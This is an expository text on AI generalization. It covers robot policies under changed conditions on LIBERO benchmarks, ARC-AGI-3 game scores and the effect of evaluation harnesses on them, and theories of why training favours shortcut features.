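Later VLAs are considerably more robust to the changes in LIBERO-Plus. In *RoboSeed*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a version of ABot-M0 that combines a small vision-language model with a network supplying geometric features. It succeeded in 96.75% of standard LIBERO episodes and, with no further training, in 80.03% of the 10,030 LIBERO-Plus variants. OpenVLA-OFT, with almost the same score on standard LIBERO, had succeeded in 69.6% of those variants, and π0 in 53.6%. Tsagkas and colleagues cite 84.6% for π0.5.

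ABot-M0 had the most trouble with two familiar changes, succeeding in 60.77% of episodes with a new starting pose and 65.67% with a new camera position. Under new lighting and backgrounds, it succeeded in about 94% or 95%. Ma and colleagues ran each variant only once, which is enough for these averages but not for judging any single variant.

Retraining can recover much of the performance lost when cameras are moved. Fei and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful episodes with varied conditions. Its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with moved cameras, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with new starting poses. The same software generated the training and test conditions, so the camera result is close to an in-distribution score. That makes the weak result for starting poses more surprising, and Fei and colleagues don't explain it.

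In *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried to make training on varied pictures more effective. They masked π0.5's wrist camera so that it could not compensate for the moving scene camera. With the wrist camera masked, π0.5 succeeded 91.1% of the time in the usual view but only 16.8% in new ones. They then rendered each moment of the demonstrations from two camera positions. Ordinary training on both pictures raised success in new views to 79.8%. Adding a penalty whenever the two pictures led to different movements raised it to 87.2%, with no loss in the usual view.

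The penalty helped only when both pictures showed the same moment. When the researchers paired pictures of different moments, success in new views fell to 25.8%. On a real robot with a camera position absent from the training data, the full method raised success from 53.3% to 74.4%. Like randomizing the coin's position in CoinRun, this method helps with a change that the designers anticipated, but it does not help the robot follow a new instruction.

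### A general model that moves the arm step by step

In 2026, researchers also began using general reasoning models to control robots directly. They call such a system a robot-use agent, by analogy with agents that operate a computer from screenshots. In their November preprint *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one without any demonstrations.

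The starting model was Qwen3.8-27B, the public model that did comparatively well on altered pictures. In each round, it receives the camera pictures, the arm's position in numbers, the instruction and a record of all earlier rounds. It writes out its reasoning, then outputs how far the gripper should move, in centimetres, and turn, in radians. Ordinary control software calculates the joint angles and moves the arm, and the next round begins once the arm has stopped.

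Training used reinforcement learning in simulation, with a reward of 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise. The model tried each task eight times from the same starting position, and the training procedure scored each attempt against the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If two of the eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success has an advantage of 0.75/0.43, or about 1.7, and each failure has an advantage of about −0.6. Training then makes all the text in the successful attempts, including the reasoning, more likely and the text in the failed ones less likely. If all eight attempts have the same result, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

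This made training difficult to start. The model initially succeeded in about 2% of episodes on the Spatial, Object and Goal suites. If every attempt has a 2% chance of success, a group of eight attempts contains a success only about 15% of the time. On the Long suite, the initial success rate was 0.4%, so only about 3% of groups would contain a success. Tang and colleagues therefore trained on the three easier suites first. By the end of that stage, the model succeeded in 39.0% of Long episodes without having practised any of those tasks, so they could then add the Long suite to training.

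The next table compares results on standard LIBERO. Tang and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, frontier models from OpenAI, with the same step-by-step procedure and without training them. "Effort" is a setting that controls how long a model reasons before it answers.

| Model | Less effort | More effort |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.3% (medium) | 80.6% (maximum) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 48.1% (medium) | 76.2% (maximum) |
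| Qwen3.8-27B after training on LIBERO | 21.9% (low) | 74.4% (very high) |
| Qwen3.8-27B before training | not reported | 1.6% (very high) |

π0.5 scores 96.9% on the same benchmark, so on familiar tasks imitation is clearly ahead. Some of the trained model's failures are failures to finish. On the Goal and Long suites, 19% and 33% of its episodes ended because the record of earlier rounds had filled all the space available to it.

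### A new task in a familiar scene

The models' ranking changes when the task changes. Tang and colleagues tested their LIBERO-trained model on four kinds of change from LIBERO-PRO, with 2,000 episodes of each, and compared the results with published ones for π0.5.

| Change | π0.5 | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| None (standard LIBERO) | 96.9% | 74.4% |
| New task in a familiar scene | 0.75% | 57.4% |
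| Objects' positions swapped | 20.8% | 57.5% |
| Instruction reworded | 95.8% | 73.3% |
| Objects restyled | 96.0% | 60.2% |
| Average of the four changes | 53.3% | 62.1% |

The first change comes closest to testing only whether the instruction guides the arm, because the policy has trained on the same picture and only the request differs. π0.5 lost 96.2 points and tended to carry out the task it had practised in that scene. The reasoning model lost 17.0 points and kept about three-quarters of its successes. Some of that loss may be because the new tasks are harder.

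The 0.75% is an average over the four suites, so π0.5 cannot have scored above 3% on any of them. That includes the Goal suite, where its standard score is 98.0%. In training on that suite, it had to use the instruction to choose among several tasks, so it had evidently learned to tell the trained instructions apart without learning to carry out a new one. The one-task-per-scene explanation therefore can't fully account for the low scores.

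When the correct movement stays the same, π0.5 does better than the reasoning model. It lost about one point when the instruction was reworded or the objects were restyled, whereas the reasoning model lost 14.2 points with restyled objects.

Across all seven kinds of change in LIBERO-Plus, π0.5 lost an average of 11.2 points (12% of its standard score) and the reasoning model lost 12.2 (16%). The reasoning model had a serious weakness with new starting poses, which alone lowered its score by 36.5 points, compared with about 20 for π0.5 in the results that Tsagkas and colleagues cite. The reasoning model is better at following a changed request, but reasoning at length does not seem to have made it robust to changes in what it receives from the camera and the arm.

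The comparison is weaker because Tang and colleagues did not run π0.5 themselves. They took its standard score from its developers' software page, and its scores for changed tasks from an early version of the LIBERO-PRO paper and from a third group. Differences in set-up could explain a few percentage points, but hardly the gap between 0.75% and 57.4%.

### An unfamiliar real robot

After LIBERO, Tang and colleagues trained the model in another simulator, RoboDojo, where a two-armed robot had to pick up a named object or, in a second task, push three blocks into a line with a set square. They then tested the model on a real two-armed robot of a different make, without training it on real pictures or movements.

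The final model succeeded in 18 of 30 trials, 12 of 20 at picking up objects and 6 of 10 at lining up blocks. That is a 60% success rate, with a 95% confidence interval of about 42% to 75%. The model trained only on LIBERO succeeded in 7 trials, and the untrained Qwen3.8-27B in none. The final model had practised both tasks in simulation, so only the robot and the real world were new to it. The LIBERO-only model's 7 successes are in one respect stronger evidence of transfer, because it had practised neither the tasks nor any two-armed robot.

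The failures were often physical. No model managed to pick up a brush or an air pump, which fell over in all six attempts. The LIBERO-only model twice stopped in an unsafe pose and once picked up the wrong object, while the final model did neither.

Training the model with poses instead of joint angles probably made this transfer easier, because each robot's own software converts a pose into joint movements and the model can control a new arm with the same kind of command. The model also gets a good deal of help from its prompt, which describes the robot's axes, where each camera points, how to turn the gripper downwards, and when an episode ends. Tang and colleagues say that success can depend considerably on this description. In two demonstrations unlike anything in its training, the model drew a simple version of a painting on a whiteboard and chose phenolphthalein to test for an alkaline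 solution, but only after the researchers had described the robot and the task in detail.

Transfer to other tasks was mixed. On RoboLab-120, a third simulated benchmark, the final model succeeded in 37.3% of episodes, compared with 5.4% before training and 28.0% for a version of π0.5 trained on real-robot data. On the hardest RoboLab tasks, its success rate was 13.2%, compared with 25.3% for the best competing policy. On the full RoboDojo benchmark of 42 tasks, it completed 21 of 540 episodes, 15 of them on the two tasks it had trained on. More than two-thirds of the episodes ended because the model ran out of room for its record of earlier rounds.

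The method is also slow. A round of reasoning takes about 4.3 seconds on a very fast processor, but occasionally more than half a minute. The successful real trials took 7 to 24 rounds. The arm stands still while the model reasons, so it could not catch a rolling ball, and in one trial a tennis ball rolled away.

### Reasoning, reinforcement learning or broad pretraining

Tang and colleagues suggest that π0.5 may fail on new tasks because it imitates demonstrations, while their model reasons about what to do. Their experiments can't confirm this because the two systems differ in many other ways. The reasoning model is about eight times as large, receives a written description of the robot, and uses standard software to execute its movements.

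The best evidence that reasoning helps is that the success rate fell from 74.4% to 21.9% when the same weights ran at low reasoning effort. This test used the standard tasks, so it shows that the model needs long reasoning to control the arm reliably, but leaves open whether reasoning is what makes it follow a new request. Some of the drop may also have come from unfamiliarity with low effort, because every training episode used the very high setting. The untrained Qwen3.8-27B also reasoned at the very high setting and succeeded in only 1.6% of episodes, so long reasoning is not sufficient by itself.

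Reinforcement learning accounted for the difference between 1.6% and 74.4%, but it doesn't always make a policy robust. RIPT-VLA was trained with reinforcement learning as well as imitation, yet in Fei and colleagues' results its scores under all seven changes are within about three points of OpenVLA-OFT's. The agents that failed on altered Atari games had also learned by reinforcement. When a scene has only one task, training with rewards doesn't encourage a policy to use the instruction any more than training on demonstrations does.

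The reasoning model had already learned to follow instructions in its broad earlier training, and reinforcement learning seems to have preserved this ability. Its average score on nine tests of mathematics, coding, instruction following and picture understanding changed by only 0.15 points. GPT-6 Astra scored 80.6% without any training by Tang and colleagues, which also suggests that broad training can supply most of what the LIBERO tasks require, although the model's training data are not public and may include robot tasks.

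Broad pretraining isn't enough by itself either, because π0.5 also starts from a vision-language model. In the experiment with swapped skills, Tsagkas and colleagues froze π0.5's vision-language part, so fine-tuning couldn't overwrite what it had learned, and trained only the part that produces movements. The robot still repeated the old skill. The object's name evidently still had its effect, and the fault lay in how the trained part turned the encoding into a movement, much as in the leg-counting test.

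The most plausible account combines all three. Broad pretraining links words to objects, reinforcement learning teaches the model to act using that link without replacing it, and written reasoning connects the request to each movement. Testing this would require training the same base model on the same tasks by imitation, with and without written reasoning, and then giving it new tasks in familiar scenes. Tang and colleagues did not try imitation because they lacked suitable demonstrations and worried that it would damage the model's general abilities.

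## General models in puzzle games they have not seen

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games released in March 2026. Unlike the robots in the last section, the player gets no instructions and has to discover both the rules and the goal by trial and error. Using fewer moves earns a higher score. At first the best general models scored below 1%, but by November several had passed 97%. The benchmark's makers, the companies behind the models and outside critics disagree about what caused the rise.

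### Intelligence as efficient learning

The games apply a definition of intelligence that Chollet proposed in 2019. He argued that high skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce that skill with enough built-in knowledge or training. The Atari agents that practised one game for hundreds of hours are an example. He defined a system's intelligence as how efficiently it acquires new skills over a range of tasks. The measure must account for the system's priors (what it knows at the start), its experience (what it meets while learning) and how far new situations differ from that experience.

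Suppose two players reach the same level of skill in a new game, one after 50 moves and the other after 5,000. If they started with the same knowledge, the first is more intelligent in Chollet's sense. But if the first had already practised on a hundred similar games, the comparison shows very little about which player is more intelligent.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about this definition, doubts that intelligence in the everyday sense is just efficient learning, but accepts efficient learning as one sign of it. That limited claim is enough for this section, which is about how well systems cope with unfamiliar conditions.

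In Chollet's first test, now called ARC-AGI-1, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, followed in 2025. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded and which runs the tests, believes that companies have since trained their models on large numbers of similar puzzles, deliberately or not. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the Foundation, reports that a Gemini 3 model wrote that green was 3 and magenta was 6 while solving a puzzle. Those are the benchmark's colour codes, but the prompt had mentioned neither the codes nor the benchmark. This shows that the model had learned the format, though not that it had been trained on the hidden puzzles.

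### A game without instructions

Each ARC-AGI-3 game takes place on a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player can press one of up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and each game uses only some of these actions. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, and relied on basic ideas, for example that objects persist and can block one another. Anyone can play 25 of the 135 games. The other 110 are hidden, and they are harder and mostly use different mechanics.

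One public game, known only by the code tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. At first the player can't tell which coloured cells are walls, which are guards and which, if any, the player controls. The player can press a key and compare the frames before and after, and whatever moved is probably the player's piece. With a few more presses, the player learns what the other keys do and which colours block the way. The player can then plan a route, but still has to guess what ends the level. Later levels add rules, and before moving, the player has to predict where a patrol will be.

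ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how GPT-6 Astra handled the game tu93 when it could write and run code. The model first wrote a program for finding routes, then one for combat and another for patrols. It used a fourth to compare its predictions with what happened.

For each completed level, the score is

level score = (h / a)²

where h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the model's number of actions. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. A game's score is a weighted average in which level 1 counts once, level 2 twice, and so on. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

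The game tu93 has nine levels, so the weights add up to 45. Suppose a model matches the baseline on the first seven levels, takes twice as many actions on the eighth and never finishes the ninth. The first seven levels contribute 1 + 2 + … + 7 = 28, and the eighth contributes 8 × 0.25 = 2. The game score is 30/45, or 67%.

A level on which the model beats the baseline can count for up to 115%, according to the paper's text, though the printed formula would allow 132%. The extra credit can offset a slower level in the same game, so a perfect total doesn't require matching the baseline on every level, although ARC Prize has described it that way. To save money, ARC Prize also stops a model that has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level. It calls the effect on the score negligible because such a slow level would earn at most 4%, but the levels come in sequence, so the model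 also loses its chance at the later ones, which count for more.

### How people did

ARC Prize says people can solve 100% of the games. It bases this claim on tests at a centre in San Francisco, where 486 members of the public tried 414 candidate games, with about ten people per game. Each person had one attempt at a game, limited to 20 to 30 minutes. A game qualified if at least two people finished all its levels.

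The 100% therefore means that each game can be solved by some people, not that a typical person can solve them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people finished the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%) at the 25 public games. Only six games were finished by more than half of their players. Nine of 13 people finished the game tu93, but only two of 14 finished bp35. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the same records that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

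The baseline h is higher than average human ability because it is the median among people who completed the level, which leaves out everyone who got stuck. A separate video-game test, AI GameStore, instead uses the median of everyone who played each game. *VISTA* (2026) reports a human sample of 106 people recruited online.

The test also makes people look less efficient than they could be, because testers earned $5 for each game they solved and nothing extra for saving moves. With limited time, it made sense for them to try a key and see what happened. A model can reason at length before each move, and *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that computation between moves doesn't affect the score.

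### Scores from March to November 2026

The table gives official scores on hidden games. The May result comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and those from July and from October onwards come from its running list of results. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| April (revised paper) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Official, minimal |
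| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | Official, minimal |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | Official, minimal |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | Official, minimal |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Standard |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% | Not stated |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% | Not stated |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% | Not stated |
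| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% | Not stated |

The running list shows the higher of GPT-6's two September results, so the later scores probably also come from provider harnesses. These later scores are hard to compare with those from before September.

Many smaller models still do badly at the games. Inkling 2 Small, released in November, scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, the older grid puzzles, but only 2.55% on the games of ARC-AGI-3. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 89.0%, 61.3% and 2.82% on the same three benchmarks. Skill at the grid puzzles evidently transfers poorly to the games, at least in the set-up ARC Prize used for these models.

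### What a harness changes

A model's weights stay the same while it plays, so anything it learns about a game during play must be in the text it receives on each turn. The harness assembles that text, and it can include every earlier frame or only the latest ones, and keep or discard the model's reasoning before each move. The same model can therefore play as if it had a good memory or hardly any, depending on the harness.

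OpenAI found that the official harness had discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after each action. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. A frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the record could hold only about 42 frames.

OpenAI then turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning from turn to turn, and the other, called compaction, replaces a long record with a summary. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. The weights were the same, so new training can't explain the gain. The 38.3% isn't comparable to the 30.2% that Claude Opus 5 scored on the hidden games, which are harder, although the two scores were widely compared.

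In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses, each at six levels of reasoning effort. Its Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. Its Provider Adapter harness preserves the hidden reasoning and uses compaction.

| Effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Very high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
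| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points to the bottom row, where Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter harness than with maximum effort in the Standard one. With no reasoning effort, there should be little hidden reasoning to preserve, so most of the gain at that setting probably comes from a fuller record of play. TNW also objects to news reports, including its own, that compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because the two figures come from different harnesses.

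That objection is right, but TNW's headline overstates it. On the minimal harnesses, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra still scored 62.7%. With the same kind of help with its memory, Sol reached only 38.3%, on easier games. The harness explains why Astra scored 99.9% instead of 62.7%, but most of the difference between Astra and earlier models comes from the models themselves.

### Which help is fair

ARC Prize originally refused to use harnesses for official scores because a person who knows the games can put much of the solution into them. In its early tests, a harness that researchers at Duke University had developed on a few public games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of the game tr87, but the model scored 0% on bp35 with or without the harness. To demonstrate how much a person can build into a harness, ARC Prize made a "Human Intelligence Harness", which scored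 95.3% on the public games according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*.

Retained reasoning and compaction contain no information about the games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet accepts general settings that are available to every customer and were not developed for the benchmark, but rules out harnesses that are "custom-made to solve the benchmark". He concedes that different settings for different companies make comparisons less even, but finds this acceptable if ARC Prize reports the settings and the cost.

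The Provider Adapter result is arguably the fairer one to compare with human performance, because human testers could remember what they had tried and why. A test that deletes a player's reasoning after every move measures both how well the player learns and how well it copes with losing that reasoning.

### Practice on similar games

A harder objection is that a company could generate thousands of games similar to the hidden ones and train its models on them. The hidden games are new, but their format has been public since a preview in 2025. *ARC-AGI-3* calls such training domain-specific overfitting and aims to discount it "to the extent possible". As with other commercial models, outsiders can't check the training data.

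The best available evidence comes from Witness, Guanghan Ning's private set of puzzle games, described in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Claude Opus 5 had nearly quadrupled the previous record on ARC-AGI-3, but it scored 43.4 on Witness, statistically level with Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5. It also improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, by much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 wrote down the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before its first move, but it scored below Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks these results fit training on similar games, although his test can't identify what data Anthropic used.

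ARC Prize attributes the result for Opus 5 to better reasoning. Both explanations could be true, since practice on many puzzle games may improve reasoning about puzzle games in general. The Witness results give reason not to treat 30% as a measure of learning in any new setting. But they come from one developer's games, and they predate GPT-6 Astra and the other models that nearly solved ARC-AGI-3. It is also unclear whether 43.4 is a poor result without people's scores on the same puzzles.

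Astra's play is the strongest evidence against brittleness. In the Provider Adapter harness at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected models to need far more exploration than people even when they succeeded. It now says that once a leading model has worked out a game's mechanics, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. Astra's notes on another public game, s5i5, listed the lengths of coloured parts, where to click to change them and the order of changes to make. If the game is new, such notes can't come from memorised solutions, but they could come from long practice at describing similar games.

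A person and a model could take equally few actions in a game after forming quite different ideas of its rules, so efficient play doesn't reveal which ideas a player used. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) makes this point about human-relative scores in general. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) includes recordings of people thinking aloud as they explore ARC-AGI-3 games, which offer some material for a closer comparison.

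OpenAI claims in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model "saturates" the benchmark. ARC Prize agrees and calls this meaningful progress towards generalization, but doesn't claim that Astra has human-level general intelligence. The benchmark's games are small, their rules never involve chance, and each level has a definite end.

The best models of late 2026 learn these games in fewer moves than most people who finish them, by the benchmark's measure. The evidence that this is general skill acquisition is weaker, because Chollet's definition also requires accounting for prior experience, and the score counts only moves made in the game. ARC Prize reserves more than 50 of the hidden games for its competition and doesn't test commercial models on them. Testing the models on those games would reduce any concern about leaks, but it wouldn't show how far the skill extends, because they have the same format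 as the rest. That would require testing both models and people on an unfamiliar kind of game.

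## Why training settles on features that fail elsewhere

Many sets of weights fit the training examples equally well, but some fail as soon as conditions change. Researchers have proposed several overlapping reasons why training so often ends with the ones that fail, and some of these reasons have much better evidence than others.

### Two features that predict the same label

Suppose each training example has a label y, which is +1 or −1, and two features. A causal but weak feature has the value y, and a strong shortcut has the value 5y. In the cow and camel pictures, the weak feature might be the animal's outline and the strong one the ground, which fills more of the picture. "Strong" here means having a larger signal, since both features predict the label perfectly.

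Logistic regression, which does the same job as the final step of a network, gives the features weights w₁ and w₂ and computes

score = w₁ · y + w₂ · 5y

It answers +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. The error measure for each example is log(1 + e^(−m)), where m = w₁ + 5w₂ is the score multiplied by the label. To reduce it, each training step makes these changes:

change in w₁ = η / (1 + e^m)

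change in w₂ = 5η / (1 + e^m)

Here η is the step size. The second change is always five times the first, so weights that start at zero stay in the ratio 1 to 5 and can be written as a and 5a. An ordinary example has a score of ay + 25ay = 26ay, which has the right sign. If the shortcut is reversed to −5y, the score is ay − 25ay = −24ay, and the answer is wrong every time. Further training increases a, which makes the classifier more confident but never corrects these answers.

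If the shortcut is reversed in a few of the training examples, the classifier can get everything right only if w₁ + 5w₂ and w₁ − 5w₂ are both positive. The maximum-margin solution, which keeps the examples as far as possible from the decision boundary, has the smallest w₁² + w₂² for which both expressions are at least 1. Adding the two conditions gives w₁ ≥ 1, and the weights (1, 0) satisfy both, so this solution uses only the causal feature. Without the exceptions, only the first condition applies, and the maximum-margin weights are again in the proportion 1 to 5.

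*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) cites proofs that such training approaches the maximum-margin solution when a straight boundary can separate the labels, but this may take a long time. If 1% of the examples are exceptions, the step size is 0.1 and every step uses all the data, the classifier is 99% accurate after one step but needs about 1,600 steps to classify the exceptions correctly. With 10% exceptions, it needs only about 100 steps.

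After a million steps with 1% exceptions, the shortcut still adds or subtracts about 2.3, while the causal feature contributes about 9.9, so a reversed shortcut five times as strong as usual would produce a wrong answer. A few exceptions can therefore correct the answers in training long before they remove the shortcut. This may be why placing the coin at random in 2% of CoinRun's training levels helped a great deal but didn't fully solve the problem.

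### Simplicity bias

The calculation treats both features as ready-made inputs, but a network has to build its features from pixels or sounds, and some are harder to build than others. Training tends to produce networks that rely on the simplest feature that works, a tendency called simplicity bias.

Shah and colleagues measured how simple a feature is by counting the straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the labels using that feature alone. One piece is enough if all the positive examples have high values and all the negative ones low values, but the boundary needs four if positive and negative examples lie in five alternating bands.

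In one experiment, researchers trained networks on data with 50 features, one simple and 49 with five bands. Each feature alone was enough for perfect accuracy. They then shuffled a feature's values among the examples to remove its relationship to the label. Shuffling the simple feature reduced accuracy to chance, while shuffling all 49 others together had no effect. When the researchers removed the simple feature from the training data, the networks learned the banded features and reached 100% accuracy, so they had been capable of using them.

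This is more extreme than the result for logistic regression, which kept some weight on the weaker feature. Shah and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer behaves this way on a similar dataset, even when the simple feature separates the labels by a much smaller distance than the complex one. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) extended the theory for these networks with a rigorous definition of simplicity bias.

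A test with images had a similar result. Each image showed a handwritten digit above a photograph, with zeros always above cars and ones always above trucks. Four standard image networks relied only on the digit, although one of them told cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained without the digit.

The bias can also reduce in-distribution accuracy, because networks may use a simple feature even when others predict better. In another experiment, the simple feature allowed at most 95% accuracy, while each banded feature allowed 100%. The networks still used only the simple one and scored about 95% on new examples.

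The banded features are artificial, so it is uncertain how far these results apply to ordinary data. Shah and colleagues hypothesize that real shortcuts are simple. That seems plausible for a metal letter on an X-ray or the height of a paddle in Pong, but it is much harder to judge how simple a feature like "taken on this hospital's scanner" is for a network. Simplicity bias may also do harm when there is no obvious shortcut. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that, even when the data are balanced, a model can perform worse on one group because that group's examples are more complex for it.

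### Underspecification

In the two-feature example, the weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 5) all classify every ordinary example correctly. An in-distribution test can't distinguish them, so the starting weights and the details of training determine which kind of solution training reaches. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it could return many models that do equally well on such a test.

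Underspecification differs from a structural conflict, in which using the shortcut improves in-distribution accuracy. The pneumonia network that could identify a patient's hospital is an example of a structural conflict. Networks trained in the same way should all fail similarly if the cause is a structural conflict, but differently if it is underspecification.

To test this, the researchers trained 50 copies of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random numbers that set the starting weights and the order of the examples. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on the standard test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated photographs, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's standard score barely predicted its score on damaged pictures.

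Broader training data reduced the losses in accuracy but did not remove the differences between copies of a network. BiT, a larger network first trained on about 300 million pictures, averaged 86.2% accuracy after fine-tuning on ImageNet. Across thirty copies that differed only in their fine-tuning, the standard deviation in accuracy was 0.1 percentage points on the standard test and 1.9 points on very low-contrast pictures.

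The same thing happened with medical photographs. Ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease varied more on pictures from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test. The unfamiliar set had only 287 pictures, compared with 3,712 in the standard test, but a statistical test suggests that the smaller sample doesn't explain the extra variation. Simple linear models can have this problem too. Among 1,000 models that predicted eye pressure from genes, accuracy on British people was only weakly related to accuracy on people from other backgrounds (rank correlation 0.135).

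These results explain the differences between copies better than the average drop in accuracy. Every copy of ResNet-50 did badly on pixelated pictures. On ObjectNet, the set of household objects in odd positions, the copies averaged 25.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of only 0.2 points. Choosing the best copy would hardly help. A much more robust set of weights may exist, but changing the random numbers did not produce one. D'Amour and colleagues acknowledge that their method explores only a small part of the possible solutions.

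### Fractured and entangled representations

Two networks can also give the same answers to every possible input and still differ internally. Kumar, Clune and colleagues argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) that ordinary training tends to produce "fractured entangled representations". A representation is fractured if the network handles one regularity with several separate mechanisms, as if it had learned to count apples separately from bricks. It is entangled if things that should be independent affect each other, as when changing the hair colour in a generated picture also changes the trees in the background.

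Their main evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing which ones would have offspring. Each picture is drawn by a small network that takes a point's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and outputs the colour there. One of these networks draws a roughly symmetrical skull. The researchers took a network with the same structure but random weights and trained it by gradient descent, the usual method of reducing error step by step, until it drew practically the same skull.

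Because the input is just a position, every neuron's output can also be displayed as a picture. In the bred network, symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and some neurons correspond to the eyes or the mouth. In the trained network, the neurons' pictures are irregular patches, and symmetry appears only in the final output. Changing one weight in the bred network may open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while changing one in the trained network produces meaningless distortion.

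The trained network's features might be orderly but spread over combinations of neurons, so that looking at single neurons would not reveal the order. Kumar and colleagues checked this by examining such combinations and by changing the weights in random directions. The trained network's skull image still became distorted, while the bred network's usually changed in a meaningful way.

The experiment doesn't show that fracture causes brittleness. Each network draws one picture, and the training data cover the whole picture, so there are no unfamiliar inputs to compare the networks on. The evidence from larger models is thin. GPT-3 added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in three out of three trials but failed all three with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake, but it may have learned either one way of adding or more separate cases. The evidence is stronger for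 a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. It tracked the board with a large collection of narrow rules for particular squares, much as KataGo seems to have learned about many kinds of ring without a general rule.

Kumar and colleagues suggest that the order of learning matters. The skull image's ancestors became symmetrical long before they looked like skulls, so later details were built on that symmetry. A language model, by contrast, learns arithmetic and calculus at the same time and may develop a separate kind of arithmetic for calculus. Gradient descent may not be the main cause, since earlier research found that networks evolved towards a fixed picture were also larger and messier than the ones people had bred.

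Two papers from 2026 qualify the hypothesis. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* reports that gradient descent can find well-organised solutions to the Picbreeder pictures, but only for a narrow range of network depths and connection patterns. *Learning the identity* studies a much simpler network that learns to copy its input from noisy examples. Many combinations of weights in its two layers produce the same copy, yet the randomness of the training steps consistently leads to particular ones. Gradient descent evidently tends towards some internal arrangements over others with the same error, and a different design or training procedure may change which ones it reaches.

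Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, tried to create more orderly representations directly. While training one network, they trained a second to compress and reconstruct its internal activity, and penalised the first when that activity was hard to compress. A network trained this way to draw a butterfly had visibly more regular features.

They also tested the method on division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around after 96. Networks often memorise the training problems in such tasks long before they can solve new ones, a delay called grokking. With the compression penalty and weight decay, a standard technique that keeps weights small, the typical network needed about a twelfth as many training steps to solve new problems as with weight decay alone. This is good evidence that the penalty changes how a network learns. But the new problems came from the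 same small table as the training problems, so the test was in-distribution and provides little evidence about shifts.

### The encoding or the final step

A network may fail in new conditions because its encoding lacks the information it needs or because the final step gives that information too little weight. The two-feature classifier has the second problem. Both features are available, and only the weights (1, 5) are wrong. Retraining it from zero weights on a set where the shortcut is reversed in half the examples keeps w₂ at zero, because the two halves push it equally in opposite directions. The classifier then learns to use only the causal feature.

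*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) applies the same idea to real networks. The method keeps the encoding fixed and retrains only the last layer on a small, balanced set of examples. This improved accuracy on the groups where the shortcut had caused errors in the original network, so the encoding must already have contained useful information about the intended feature.

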